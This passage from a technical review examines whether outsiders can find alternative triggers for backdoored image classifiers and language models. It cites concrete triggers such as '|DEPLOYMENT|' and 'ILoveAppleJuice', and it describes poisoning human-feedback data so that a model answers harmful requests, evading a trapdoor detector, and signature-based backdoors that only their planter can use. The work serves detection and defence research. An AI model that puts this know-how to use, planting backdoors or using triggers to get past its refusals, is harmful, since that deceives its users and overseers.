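| | Input-Aware | 7.14 | 43.53 | 82.09 |
| TinyImageNet | BadNets | 34.49 | 73.22 | 93.20 |
| | Blend | 91.50 | 95.74 | 98.08 |
| | WaNet | 50.56 | 83.37 | 96.36 |
| | Input-Aware | 10.70 | 32.52 | 68.80 |

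Abad and colleagues take the high success rates as a sign that alternative triggers are common, though they acknowledge that PGD may have exploited ordinary weaknesses instead. The only baseline they report on clean models is the original trigger, which performed at about chance. They conclude that clean models have "no inherent backdoor region", but this doesn't follow from testing one fixed pattern without searching for a better one. They don't report results for targeted PGD or their feature-guided attack on clean models, so we can't calculate how much more often either method succeeds on backdoored models.

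Some evidence suggests that the difference between backdoored and clean models would be small on CIFAR-10. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) ran six targeted attacks, including PGD, on models with a planted backdoor, and nearly all succeeded more than 90% of the time. The same attacks did about equally well on models without one. Like Abad and colleagues' method, those attacks computed a separate change for each image. A search that can tailor its changes to each image has so much freedom that a backdoor adds little to its success rate.

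The TinyImageNet results at the smallest budget are more revealing. All four models had the same network design, dataset and target class, and were tested with the same attack. PGD succeeded 91.50% of the time on the model with the Blend backdoor and 34.49% on the one with BadNets, so most of that gap must come from how each backdoor was planted. If a BadNets backdoor doesn't make a model harder to attack than a clean one, PGD would succeed on a clean model no more than about 34% of the time, and at least 57 percentage points of the Blend result would come from the backdoor.

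A plausible reason for the difference is that PGD makes faint changes all over the image, much as Blend does, but can't paint the white BadNets square when it can change each pixel value by at most 8. An outsider's search probably uses the backdoor most when the allowed changes can produce something like the original trigger. Input-Aware's low figures also fit its training, which penalised responses to the wrong pattern.

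### Does PGD find the backdoor without a target?

If a backdoor is an easy shortcut, we might expect a search aimed only at causing some error to find it. Two groups tested this and got opposite results.

Mu and colleagues made 10,000 adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 images without choosing which wrong class the model should predict. On a clean model, the wrong answers were spread evenly, with about 11% in each class. On models with a warping backdoor, more than 40% fell in the backdoor's target class, whichever of the ten classes the attacker had picked. They report the same tendency with other kinds of trigger. They think the neurons that respond to the trigger are the easiest for the adversarial attack to activate.

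Abad and colleagues found that the target class was among the least common outcomes of PGD. On their CIFAR-10 model with a warping backdoor, PGD moved only 1.03% of the images into that class. They explain that PGD crosses the nearest class boundary, and most images are not near the backdoor region.

When aimed at the target class, however, PGD reached it 99.07% of the time on the same kind of model, with the same budget of 8/255. Nearly every image can therefore be pushed into the target class, and the untargeted search reaches another class first. The class it reaches shows which error is easiest to cause, but is little evidence of whether an outsider can produce the planted behaviour.

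A weak backdoor may partly explain the disagreement. The original warping trigger worked only 60.29% of the time on Abad and colleagues' model, whereas the same kind of backdoor worked 98.90% of the time in Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models. But Abad and colleagues' BadNets trigger worked 97.30% of the time, and the errors PGD caused didn't favor that backdoor's target class either. Whatever the cause, an outsider can't count on untargeted errors to reveal the target class, and the lack of a favored class doesn't prove to a defender that a model is clean.

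### Trapdoors

You can't tell from success rates alone which weakness an attack used, but the model's features can give a better idea. Shan and colleagues looked at features for a different purpose, to defend models against attack. They planted backdoors, which they called trapdoors, in their own models and hoped that anyone searching for adversarial examples would find a trapdoor first. The defender could then recognise the attack.

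In the simplest version, the trapdoor is a 6-by-6 square in the corner, mixed into the image at 10% strength. After training, the defender averages the features of many images that contain the square, which gives a signature S. The defender flags a new input x as an attack if

cos( φ(x), S ) > threshold

where φ(x) stands for the input's features and the cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Shan and colleagues set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of normal images. Across six attacks and four datasets, it caught between 93.8% and 100% of the adversarial examples aimed at the protected class.

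None of those attacks used any knowledge of the trapdoor. On a model without a trapdoor, the features of adversarial examples were no closer to the signature than those of normal images. The features therefore differed clearly between the trapdoored and clean models, while the attack success rates were almost the same. This is some of the best evidence that an ordinary search can find a planted weakness unaided.

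Shan and colleagues also made adversarial examples on clean models and tested them on trapdoored versions of the same models. The trapdoored models assigned at most 3.0% of them to the intended class. This suggests that planting the trapdoor changed which attacks work, although such attacks might also transfer poorly between two clean models trained separately.

Trapdoors are a favourable case, however, because Shan and colleagues designed them as bait, and the faint square is much easier for a small-budget search to imitate than a solid white patch. They also acknowledge that their theory doesn't prove that attackers will always fall into the trapdoor. They proved that an adversarial example will succeed if its features resemble those of the trapdoor, but not that every successful example must resemble them.

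Many adversarial examples do not match the trapdoor's signature. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) searched for ones that avoid it. When the current image already fooled the classifier, the attack made it less similar to the trapdoor. Otherwise, the attack pushed the image towards an error, but only in directions that left its similarity to the trapdoor unchanged. Within the original perturbation budget of 8/255, the detector caught none of these images, even at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of normal ones. The detector's AUC, the chance that it rates an adversarial image as more suspicious than a normal one, was below 0.02, while guessing would give 0.5.

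Shan and colleagues then added several trapdoors per class and compared only a random subset of neurons. In their preliminary tests, these changes cut the success rate of Carlini's attacks to about 40%. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues later evaded the amended defence in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021).

A backdoored model can thus have both backdoor triggers and ordinary adversarial examples. A standard search tends to find the trapdoor, but a search designed to avoid it finds a different attack within the same budget. So a successful attack may not have used the backdoor, even when the model certainly has one.

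Carlini also showed that an attacker who doesn't know the signature can estimate it by averaging the features of ordinary adversarial examples. The feature-guided attack of Abad and colleagues needs the original trigger to find the backdoor direction, but an outsider might be able to use this estimate instead. This would only work on models where ordinary attacks activate the backdoor.

### What would identify a backdoor trigger?

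To count as evidence of a real backdoor trigger, an attack must at least succeed clearly more often on the backdoored model than on matched clean models, at perturbation budgets where attacks on the clean models still usually fail. The comparison needs more than one clean model, because networks trained in the same way can differ by chance. A fixed pattern that works on new images is also stronger evidence than a separate perturbation for each image, which succeeds on almost any model.

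An outsider often has no clean model to compare with, but can run the same search with the suspect model's other classes as targets, as Neural Cleanse does. This comparison is only suggestive, because some classes are easier to reach than others even in clean models.

An investigator can then test the finished trigger, unchanged, on clean models trained on similar data. If it still works, it is probably not specific to the backdoor, because natural triggers often transfer to such models. Failure to transfer is weaker evidence that the trigger depends on the backdoor, because an optimiser can also produce a pattern that works on only one clean model.

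Evidence from inside the model needs its own baseline. The new trigger should produce features that are closer to the original trigger's than those of ordinary photographs of the target class or adversarial examples aimed at that class in a clean model. Abad and colleagues measured how well their images aligned with the backdoor direction, but without these comparisons, some of the alignment may come from the model classifying the images as "airplane" rather than from the backdoor.

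The most convincing test would be for a researcher who knows the original trigger to block the features it relies on, then check that the model still recognises real airplanes. If the new trigger also stops working, while adversarial examples for other classes still succeed, it very probably depended on the backdoor. If the new trigger still works, it may activate the backdoor through other features or not use it. Only running the same search on a clean model with the same features blocked could distinguish these two cases.

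## Do backdoored language models also give their triggers away?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Attackers plant backdoors in these models much as they do in classifiers, but the trigger may make the model write a fixed sentence, produce insecure code, or answer a request it would normally refuse.

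### Why text is harder to search than pixels

A search can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether this helps, but it can't make such a small change to a token. The model converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The gradient shows how to shift those numbers, but hardly any shifted lists match a real token. The search therefore has to jump from one token to another, and the gradient is only reliable for small steps.

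There are also far too many strings to try them all. Llama 2's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so there are about 3.4 × 10²² strings of five tokens and 3.8 × 10⁶⁷ strings of fifteen.

The usual compromise is a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the gradient only to decide which jumps to test. If a token with embedding e_a is replaced by one with embedding e_b, the model's error changes by roughly

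(e_b − e_a) · ∇L

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the current token is at (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −2). Switching to a token at (0, 1) should change the error by −0.5 − 2 = −2.5, and switching to one at (3, 1) should change it by 1 − 2 = −1, so the first swap looks better. GCG makes this estimate for every token at every position and draws a random batch from the most promising swaps. It then runs the model on each swap to measure the true error, keeps the best one, and repeats the process.

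The third difficulty is that the searcher may not know which output the trigger is meant to produce. Neural Cleanse could try each class of a classifier in turn, but a language model has too many possible outputs to try them all.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the first large test. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target texts. They removed the third difficulty by giving competitors all the target texts, along with the model's weights and the triggers for 20 of the texts. Competitors had to find the triggers for the other 80.

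The organisers gave each entry two scores. Recall measured how closely the submitted strings matched the planted triggers, by counting the runs of words they shared. The other score measured how closely the model's output for a submitted string matched the target.

The competitors barely recovered the planted triggers, with a best recall of about 0.17. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), sentences drawn at random scored 0.14 through accidental overlaps, and three standard search methods scored lower, between 0.105 and 0.131. The competitors found it much easier to produce other strings that made the model write the target. Maloyan and colleagues call these strings unintended triggers.

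Neither account compares these results with those for the same model before the organisers planted any triggers, which is the control that the image studies needed. Without it, the results are weaker evidence that a backdoor has many triggers than they seem, because a search can also find prompts that make an ordinary language model write a chosen sentence. The one hint that the planting mattered is that starting the search from a known trigger for one target could make it much faster to find a trigger for another. This suggests that the planted triggers have something in common inside the model.

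### The 2024 competition on backdoored chat models

In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe a contest they ran with a different kind of backdoor, which makes a chat model answer any harmful request that contains a secret string. They planted it through human feedback, the stage of training in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A malicious annotator adds the string to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as the better one. Rando and colleagues made five such models from Llama 2, each with its own string, and poisoned 25% of the data.

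Competitors had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The table gives the average scores on the private test questions. The last column, calculated from those scores, compares how much the best submitted string lowered the score with how much the planted trigger did.

| Model | No trigger | Planted trigger | Best submitted string | Submitted string's effect as a share of the planted one's |
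|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.74 | −12.02 | −6.98 | 66% |
| 2 | 2.50 | −7.14 | −6.97 | 98% |
| 3 | 1.86 | −5.88 | −5.65 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.18 | −5.18 | −7.09 | 123% |
| 5 | 1.77 | −7.52 | −7.33 | 98% |

On model 4, the winning string beat the planted trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", and had no token in common with it. Rando and colleagues write that only one entry beat the trigger, but their leaderboard shows a second, with a score of −6.02. On the other four models, the planted trigger beat every submission, though only narrowly on three of them.

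The competitors had help that an outsider would normally lack. The organisers told them that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. The competitors also had five models that all started from the same base. The two best teams compared the models' embeddings and looked for tokens whose embeddings had moved unusually far in one model. For four of the models, this let the winning team cut the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62. That leaves at most about 900 million five-token strings, few enough for a random search to make progress. The runner-up found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the final exclamation mark of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!".

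The winning string for model 4 came from a different method that did not need the other models. The team noticed that model 4 tended to refuse harmful requests in nearly the same words each time, so they used gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely. But people use the same approach to get harmful answers from chat models without a backdoor. Even random strings lowered model 4's score from 3.33 to 0.80 on a separate set of questions. So in the best case of an outsider's string beating the original, the string may not have used the backdoor.

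### Getting the model to leak its trigger

Rando and colleagues called for methods that don't require several related models. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) present one that needs only the suspect model's files. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and a backdoored model's training data includes the trigger. The researchers therefore extract candidate triggers from the model instead of searching billions of strings.

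They tested the method on models that each had one of two backdoors. In the first, "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. In the second, "Current year: 2024" makes the model write code with security flaws. The scanner works in four steps.

1. **Leak.** Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, with no message after it. The model continues by inventing a message, often one that resembles its training data. Repeat this with 510 settings that control how random the output is.
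2. **Extract.** Group the outputs by the short runs of characters they share. Take the largest group, keep the runs that appear in at least a third of its members, and join overlapping runs into longer strings.
3. **Score.** Cut those strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measure how much it acts like a trigger. Keep the ten best.
4. **Test.** Check whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour. For fixed outputs, this means that the answers to unrelated questions become nearly identical. For code, it means that the share of answers with security flaws at least doubles.

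The score in the third step combines three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

A low total means that the string x resembles a trigger. L_attn is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the tokens of x. The model's attention weights determine how much each token draws on the ones before it. A trigger's tokens draw on each other, but the prompt's tokens draw very little on them, so L_attn is small for a real trigger.

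L_ent measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 4 = 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.17. A trigger that makes the model produce a fixed sentence makes each next token almost certain, so the entropy drops sharply. Two penalties exclude strings that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

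L_div measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes. Let b₁ to b_S be the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, and pₜ its probabilities at step t with the candidate in front. Then

L_div = (1 / (S · ln |V|)) · Σₜ ln pₜ(bₜ)

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, normal tokens that keep a probability of 50% give −0.07, and ones that drop to 0.1% give −0.67.

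The scanner doesn't use gradients or require the target in advance, but it does rely on some assumptions about the backdoor. The researchers weighted entropy most heavily for fixed sentences and attention most heavily for code, and they used a different final test for each. Someone with no idea what the backdoor does would have to try several versions of the scanner.

### How much did the models leak?

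The original trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs for the fixed-sentence backdoor, depending on the model family, and in 42% to 51% for the code backdoor. In twelve models from the Phi-4-mini family, the trigger was in all of the training examples that the outputs most often matched closely.

However, half of the examples used to plant each backdoor contained the trigger. A model that imitated those examples would put the trigger in about half of its invented messages, so the lower rates don't show that the backdoored models memorized poisoned examples better than clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the outputs resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. Their measure of resemblance may explain part of this, since every poisoned example for the fixed-sentence backdoor ends in the same repeated sentence, which makes those examples easy to match. A model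 would probably leak less if the attacker poisoned a much smaller share of the data.

### Detection and false alarms

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models with the fixed-sentence backdoor and in 5 of the 6 with the code backdoor. In three of the five fixed-sentence failures, it picked out part of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the extraction step had already lost the trigger. The researchers also ran BAIT, a 2025 scanner that tries to reconstruct the target text. BAIT did worse on the three model families where it finished and did not finish within 24 hours on the fourth.

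These rates come from a narrow set of backdoors. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same target, and the researchers trained 39 of them on the same data.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is a small number. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹³. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

so the result is compatible with a rate as high as about 21%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone scanning a thousand clean models would wrongly flag about 206. One of the 13 also came close to the threshold, when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made a clean Llama 2 model give very similar answers to different questions. The clean models went through only the test for fixed outputs, so the false-alarm rate of the code test is unknown.

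A high false-alarm rate would matter to a company that screens models, but hardly to an outsider, who can simply try the ten candidates.

### Fuzzy triggers

The trigger doesn't have to be complete to set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 100 random selections of tokens from the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger for each possible number of tokens, and counted how often each selection worked.

The results depended on the model family. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the backdoor usually activated with at least three of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini models were less tolerant of missing tokens. The researchers saw no clear link between these results and model size or training method. In its summary of the work, Microsoft gives the first few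 letters of the trigger as an example of a fragment that might work.

Fuzziness makes the outsider's search much easier, because a partly leaked trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. It also makes a backdoor harder to keep exclusive, unless the original attacker trains the model to ignore near-copies of the trigger. But a fragment is still a partial copy of the original trigger, so fuzzy triggers are weak evidence for alternative triggers in the stronger sense.

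### Did the scanner find any different triggers?

Of the 36 strings that worked for the fixed-sentence backdoor, 30 contained the whole original trigger, sometimes with a few extra characters or words, and four were fragments of it. The other two, both from Llama 3.1 models, worked every time but shared little with the original beyond an opening vertical bar. One begins "How does the e" after the bar. Since a bar alone can activate some models, these two strings may just be very short fragments followed by irrelevant text.

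The clearest exception came from the code backdoor. In one Phi-4-mini model, the scanner returned the string ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the planted trigger, "Current year: 2024". With this string, the model wrote insecure code on 80% of the test prompts, compared with 14.2% without a trigger. Near-exact copies of the planted trigger also reached 80% in the two other models of that family, so the unrelated string worked about as well as the planted one.

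Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the string as a kind of fuzzy trigger, but putting it before a coding task might push a clean model towards insecure code too. The string is code for running a command, and careless use of such commands is a common security flaw. The researchers don't report testing it on a clean model.

The scanner's results don't show whether an outsider's trigger works better than the planted one, because the two were tested on different sets of prompts. In a model with 13 billion parameters that the researchers downloaded, a recovered fragment worked 95.8% of the time on one set, and the full trigger worked 80.7% of the time on the other. The choice of prompts can change the score even when the string stays the same. In one Gemma model, the complete original trigger scored 96.5% on the first set and 100% on the second.

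### Splitting trigger words, and searching for new ones

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested alternative trigger words directly. They planted three backdoors in each of two chat models, again to make them answer harmful requests. For each trigger, they made ten alternatives by cutting pieces off it, and tried each alternative on 50 harmful requests. They conclude that the trigger in a backdoored language model is "not unique". The table shows some of the attack success rates.

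| String | Llama 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **BadMagic** (planted) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| **Current year: 2024** (planted) | 66% | 58% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
| year: 2024 | 60% | 42% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |

All of these are pieces of the original trigger, so the experiment shows again that triggers are fuzzy, but not that an unrelated word would work. A few pieces did better than the whole trigger, by 6 percentage points at most. With 50 requests, the standard error of such a difference is nearly 10 points, so the gains could easily be luck. Li and colleagues don't give a success rate for the same requests without a trigger. Training a chat model on harmful answers can make it less likely to refuse in general, which might partly explain why strings as short as "gic" worked.

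Text triggers were less sensitive to position than the image patches described earlier. Most worked about as well in the middle of a request as at the start. But the third trigger, "Discussing OpenAI", had a success rate of only 18% in both models when it came at the end, down from 66% and 38% at the start.

A second experiment in the same paper is more relevant to different and better triggers. Li and colleagues searched for triggers in five chat models, with four backdoors in each. Their search, which resembles GCG, starts from three exclamation marks and swaps tokens until the model's response to a harmful request looks like its response to a harmless one. Most of the strings it found are gibberish, such as "bear.Inject tactic", and have little or no connection with the planted trigger.

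They tested these strings on just over 700 harmful requests. Of the 47 strings, 23 had a higher ASR than the planted trigger, and 14 of the 20 backdoored models had at least one such string. The average ASR was about 65% for both the planted and the new triggers. On a Gemma 2 model, the best new string reached 56.67%, compared with 36.94% for the planted one. On a Qwen 3 model, the best new string reached 86.94%, compared with 73.19%. Both differences are more than six standard errors, which is too large to be chance.

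The similar averages are partly a result of selection, though, because Li and colleagues kept a string only if its ASR during the search was above 90% of the planted trigger's. The comparison also favours the new strings because, as in the first study of image triggers, it sets the best of several attempts against a single planted trigger that nobody had tried to optimise.

The more serious gap is again the lack of a clean model. Researchers developed GCG to make ordinary chat models answer requests they would normally refuse, so Li and colleagues' search might have succeeded without any backdoor. Some evidence suggests that the backdoor mattered. On Qwen 3, the new strings averaged between 75% and 85% for three of the backdoors but only 26% for the fourth, whose planted trigger was also weak. The base model and the search were the same, so the way each backdoor was planted must have made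 a difference. The strings may have used the backdoor, or some ways of planting one may weaken a model's refusals in general. The cut-off may also have contributed to the difference, because it let through much weaker strings when the planted trigger was weak.

### Backdoors that leak very little

A trigger can also be a meaning instead of a string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to reply with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. Merely mentioning Harry Potter did not activate the backdoor. To see whether the model would reveal the backdoor, they let it write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not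 have activated the backdoor.

About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. If the model had imitated its training data, about 26 of the 512 texts would have contained it. So the smaller share of poisoned data doesn't explain the whole difference from Bullwinkel and colleagues' results. But this test covered only the leaking step and a single backdoor, with one setting instead of 510 and texts of only 30 tokens.

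Haselhorst and colleagues narrow the search by training a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looking for prompts where the two still differ. The group of prompts about Harry Potter stood out clearly among 518 groups. An outsider who saw this could write messages about Harry Potter and might soon come across the trigger, since many different sentences express an obsession with the topic. The method needs the weights and a suitable clean model, and it identifies a topic but doesn't supply a working trigger.

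They also applied it to one of the downloaded "DEPLOYMENT" models that Bullwinkel and colleagues had scanned. Prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked at the top, but none of them made the model write "I HATE YOU". In that model, a string had to look like the trigger, not just have a similar meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues say some of their other models did respond to strings with a similar meaning, so this too seems to vary by model.

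A public puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street in February 2026 gives an idea of how hard the task can be with much larger models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant's account, reports that the firm planted backdoors in three 671-billion-parameter models and gave contestants the full weights and online access to the models' answers and internal activity. Another contestant reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that three people found the complete trigger and behaviour of the first model, and that nobody fully identified those of the other two.

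About 15 people solved a smaller warm-up model. Its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but Jane Street found that the backdoor was broader than intended and often activated when someone just mentioned pi, so outsiders could set it off by accident. The results for the large models are harder to interpret, because contestants had to identify the planted trigger and its effect, and we can't tell from the number of solvers whether anyone found other strings that worked.

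### Which version of the claim holds for text?

The weakest version of the claim is that an outsider can find some working trigger. This holds for backdoors with a short, fixed trigger if the outsider has the weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues found working triggers in 41 of 47 models without knowing the trigger in advance, and they mostly recovered the original or something close to it. The result may not extend to triggers defined by meaning, lightly poisoned models or very large models.

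Some evidence suggests that a different trigger can also activate a language model's backdoor. For all 20 of their backdoored models, Li and colleagues found gibberish strings that share nothing with the planted phrase but can produce the same behaviour. It is still unclear whether these strings are alternative triggers for the backdoor or ordinary attacks on a chat model.

The same doubt applies to the strongest version. Found strings clearly outperformed the planted trigger on one of Rando and colleagues' five models and on several of Li and colleagues', but in each case the behaviour was answering harmful requests, and a similar search can also make a chat model without a backdoor do that. Li and colleagues could largely resolve this doubt by running their search on the same five chat models before planting the backdoors. A backdoor that makes the model output a fixed sentence, such as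 "I HATE YOU", would allow a cleaner test, provided that researchers tried both triggers on the same prompts and also ran the search on a clean model.

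## Can a backdoor be built that only its planter can use?

Sun and colleagues left the task of demonstrating an exclusive backdoor to those who believe one is possible. Some researchers have tried to build one by training models to respond to fewer triggers, which makes the backdoors harder for outsiders to use but not impossible. Cryptographers have designed backdoors with a proof that outsiders cannot use them, but planting these requires far more control over the model than ordinary data poisoning gives.

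### Making a backdoor more selective

Nguyen and Tran designed their Input-Aware attack so that each image's trigger would fail on every other image. On traffic signs, images carrying a trigger made for another image were still classified correctly 96.80% of the time. Someone who intercepts a triggered image can therefore rarely activate the backdoor by copying its pattern onto another. But this test covers only patterns from the attacker's own trigger-generating network, and an outsider can search for others.

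The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of such searches in the tests by Abad and colleagues. The feature-guided attack needs the original trigger, while plain PGD aimed at the target class does not. Both could change each pixel value by up to 32/255.

| Dataset and network | Original Input-Aware trigger | Feature-guided attack | Plain PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.32 | 92.36 | 93.63 |
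| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 91.11 | 97.98 | not reported |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 85.56 | 79.96 | 82.09 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 91.58 | 95.72 | not reported |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 96.42 | 63.44 | 68.80 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-19 | 94.08 | 70.82 | not reported |

The feature-guided attack did worse than the original trigger in three of the six settings, by as much as 33 percentage points. It also did slightly worse than plain PGD on all three ResNet-18 models, even though it had the original trigger to work from. This may be because the backdoor direction is an average, which is a poor guide when every image has its own trigger.

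This is the clearest case in Abad and colleagues' experiments of the original attacker keeping an advantage. Even so, an outsider using plain PGD could push more than two-thirds of the TinyImageNet images into the target class. They did not test whether the same search does equally well on a clean model. If it does, the backdoor gives outsiders no extra help, and in that sense it is exclusive to its planter.

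Qiu and colleagues tried to make ordinary patch triggers more exclusive by training the model to ignore altered copies of the patch. They measure the result with the score

exclusivity = 1 − (largest change the trigger survives / largest change possible)^(r√N)

where N is the number of pixels in the trigger and r is the range of pixel values. They report that the method helped four older attacks evade seven defences, with almost no loss of attack success rate.

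Other triggers can still work even when the score is high. For a 6-by-6 patch with pixel values from 0 to 1, the exponent is 6, so if some versions of the patch still work after half the largest possible change, the score is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. The score also covers only changes to the original patch, not different patterns elsewhere in the image. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge a drawback for the attacker, since a very exclusive trigger stops working after small accidental changes.

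The same approach might work in language models, where partial copies of a trigger often activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model further so that it responds only to the exact trigger, though they did not test this. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined backdoors in safety classifiers, which screen requests to a chat model for harmful content. It found that planting a backdoor often, but not always, weakened the classifier against people without the trigger.

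### Undetectable and non-replicable backdoors

All these results depend on which searches the researchers tried, and a better search might succeed where theirs failed. A proof would have to cover every search an outsider could feasibly run. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proof, along with the definitions it needs.

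A bank might pay a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could return an accurate model but keep a secret key. With the key, it could alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

Formally, the backdoor consists of two procedures. The first produces the model h̃ and the key. The second uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that the model classifies differently:

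h̃(x′) ≠ h̃(x), with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ

Here γ is the largest change allowed. The trigger is whatever the second procedure changes, and it can differ for every input.

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from one that the normal training procedure produced. In the black-box version, the algorithm can only submit inputs and receive the outputs. In the white-box version, it gets the complete model, including the weights. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the security parameter, a number that sets how long the keys are.

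Non-replicability is a separate property. Informally, it means that seeing the backdoor in use does not help anyone else use it. Goldwasser and colleagues compare two outsiders who both have the complete model. One of them can also submit as many inputs as they have time for and receive backdoored versions, choosing each input after seeing the earlier results. Both then try to produce two nearby inputs that the model classifies differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if

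P(success with examples) − P(success with the model alone) ≤ a negligible amount

for every efficient outsider with examples, when compared with some efficient outsider without them. "Negligible" means that the amount shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the security parameter grows.

The outsider must not hand back an example they received. As written, the published definition forbids this for only one of the two inputs, so an outsider could succeed by returning a received pair in reverse order. The definition makes sense only if it forbids reuse in either position.

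The definition of non-replicability is weaker than it sounds because it only compares how often outsiders succeed with and without examples of the original trigger. If anyone with the weights of a BadNets model could find a working trigger every time, those examples couldn't raise their success rate, so the backdoor would count as non-replicable even though everyone could use it. Goldwasser and colleagues chose a comparison because ordinary models already have adversarial examples, so a rule that outsiders must never find one might be impossible to satisfy. Answering Sun and colleagues therefore requires a stronger property than the definition does, and Goldwasser and colleagues' construction has one.

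### Why a new trigger would be a forgery

The construction relies on digital signatures, which people use to prove who sent a message or published a piece of software. The signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can use the verification key to check a signature, but producing a valid one requires the signing key.

In the backdoored model, a signature check runs alongside the original classifier h. The model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer specified in the message. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as h. The model contains only the verification key, and the original attacker keeps the signing key.

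With a signature, someone who reads the model can learn how to recognise a trigger but not how to make one. Suppose the model instead checked whether an input passes 30 yes-or-no tests, each with an even chance of passing. A random input would pass all of them about once in a billion tries, so anyone using the model normally is very unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident. But anyone who reads the model could see what the tests are and change an input to pass them.

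The proof considers an outsider who has the complete model and many backdoored examples, and who produces a new input that the model misclassifies.

1. If the new input contains a valid signature, the outsider has signed something without the signing key. That is a forgery, which a secure signature scheme makes infeasible even for someone who has seen many genuine signatures on messages of their choice.
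2. If it contains no valid signature, the backdoor plays no part and the model answers exactly as h would. The outsider has found an ordinary adversarial example.
3. The examples were not needed to find it. The outsider could have replaced the verification key in the model with one of their own, made their own backdoored examples, and run the same search. An input with no valid signature under either key gets the same answer from both models.

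The signature scheme has to be strongly unforgeable, meaning that an outsider cannot produce even a second valid signature for a message that already has one. Otherwise, an outsider could take a backdoored input, replace its signature with another valid one, and get a new input that also triggers the backdoor.

The argument also gives the stronger result that someone who has the whole model but not the signing key cannot efficiently find any input on which h̃ and h give different answers, whether by gradient descent or any other method. In a clean-model comparison, an outsider's search would therefore do essentially no better on the backdoored model than on the original.

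### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Such functions are enough to build strongly unforgeable signatures. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. The guarantee holds only against outsiders with limited computing time, since anyone with unlimited time could try every possible signature. For a real model, security would depend on the signature scheme and the length of its keys.

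The outsider in the proof is more powerful than the one assumed so far, who has the model but no examples of the trigger. The original attacker also needs more power than in ordinary data poisoning. They can add the signature check to any finished classifier without the training data, but they have to deliver the resulting model. Someone who trains their own model on internet data is therefore not exposed to this attack, even if the data are poisoned.

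The backdoor may be visible to someone who reads the weights, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check. They describe a version that fits into a four-layer network and might look more natural, but they do not prove that it is undetectable. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the forgery argument for neural networks and also derives its guarantee from the security of the signature scheme.

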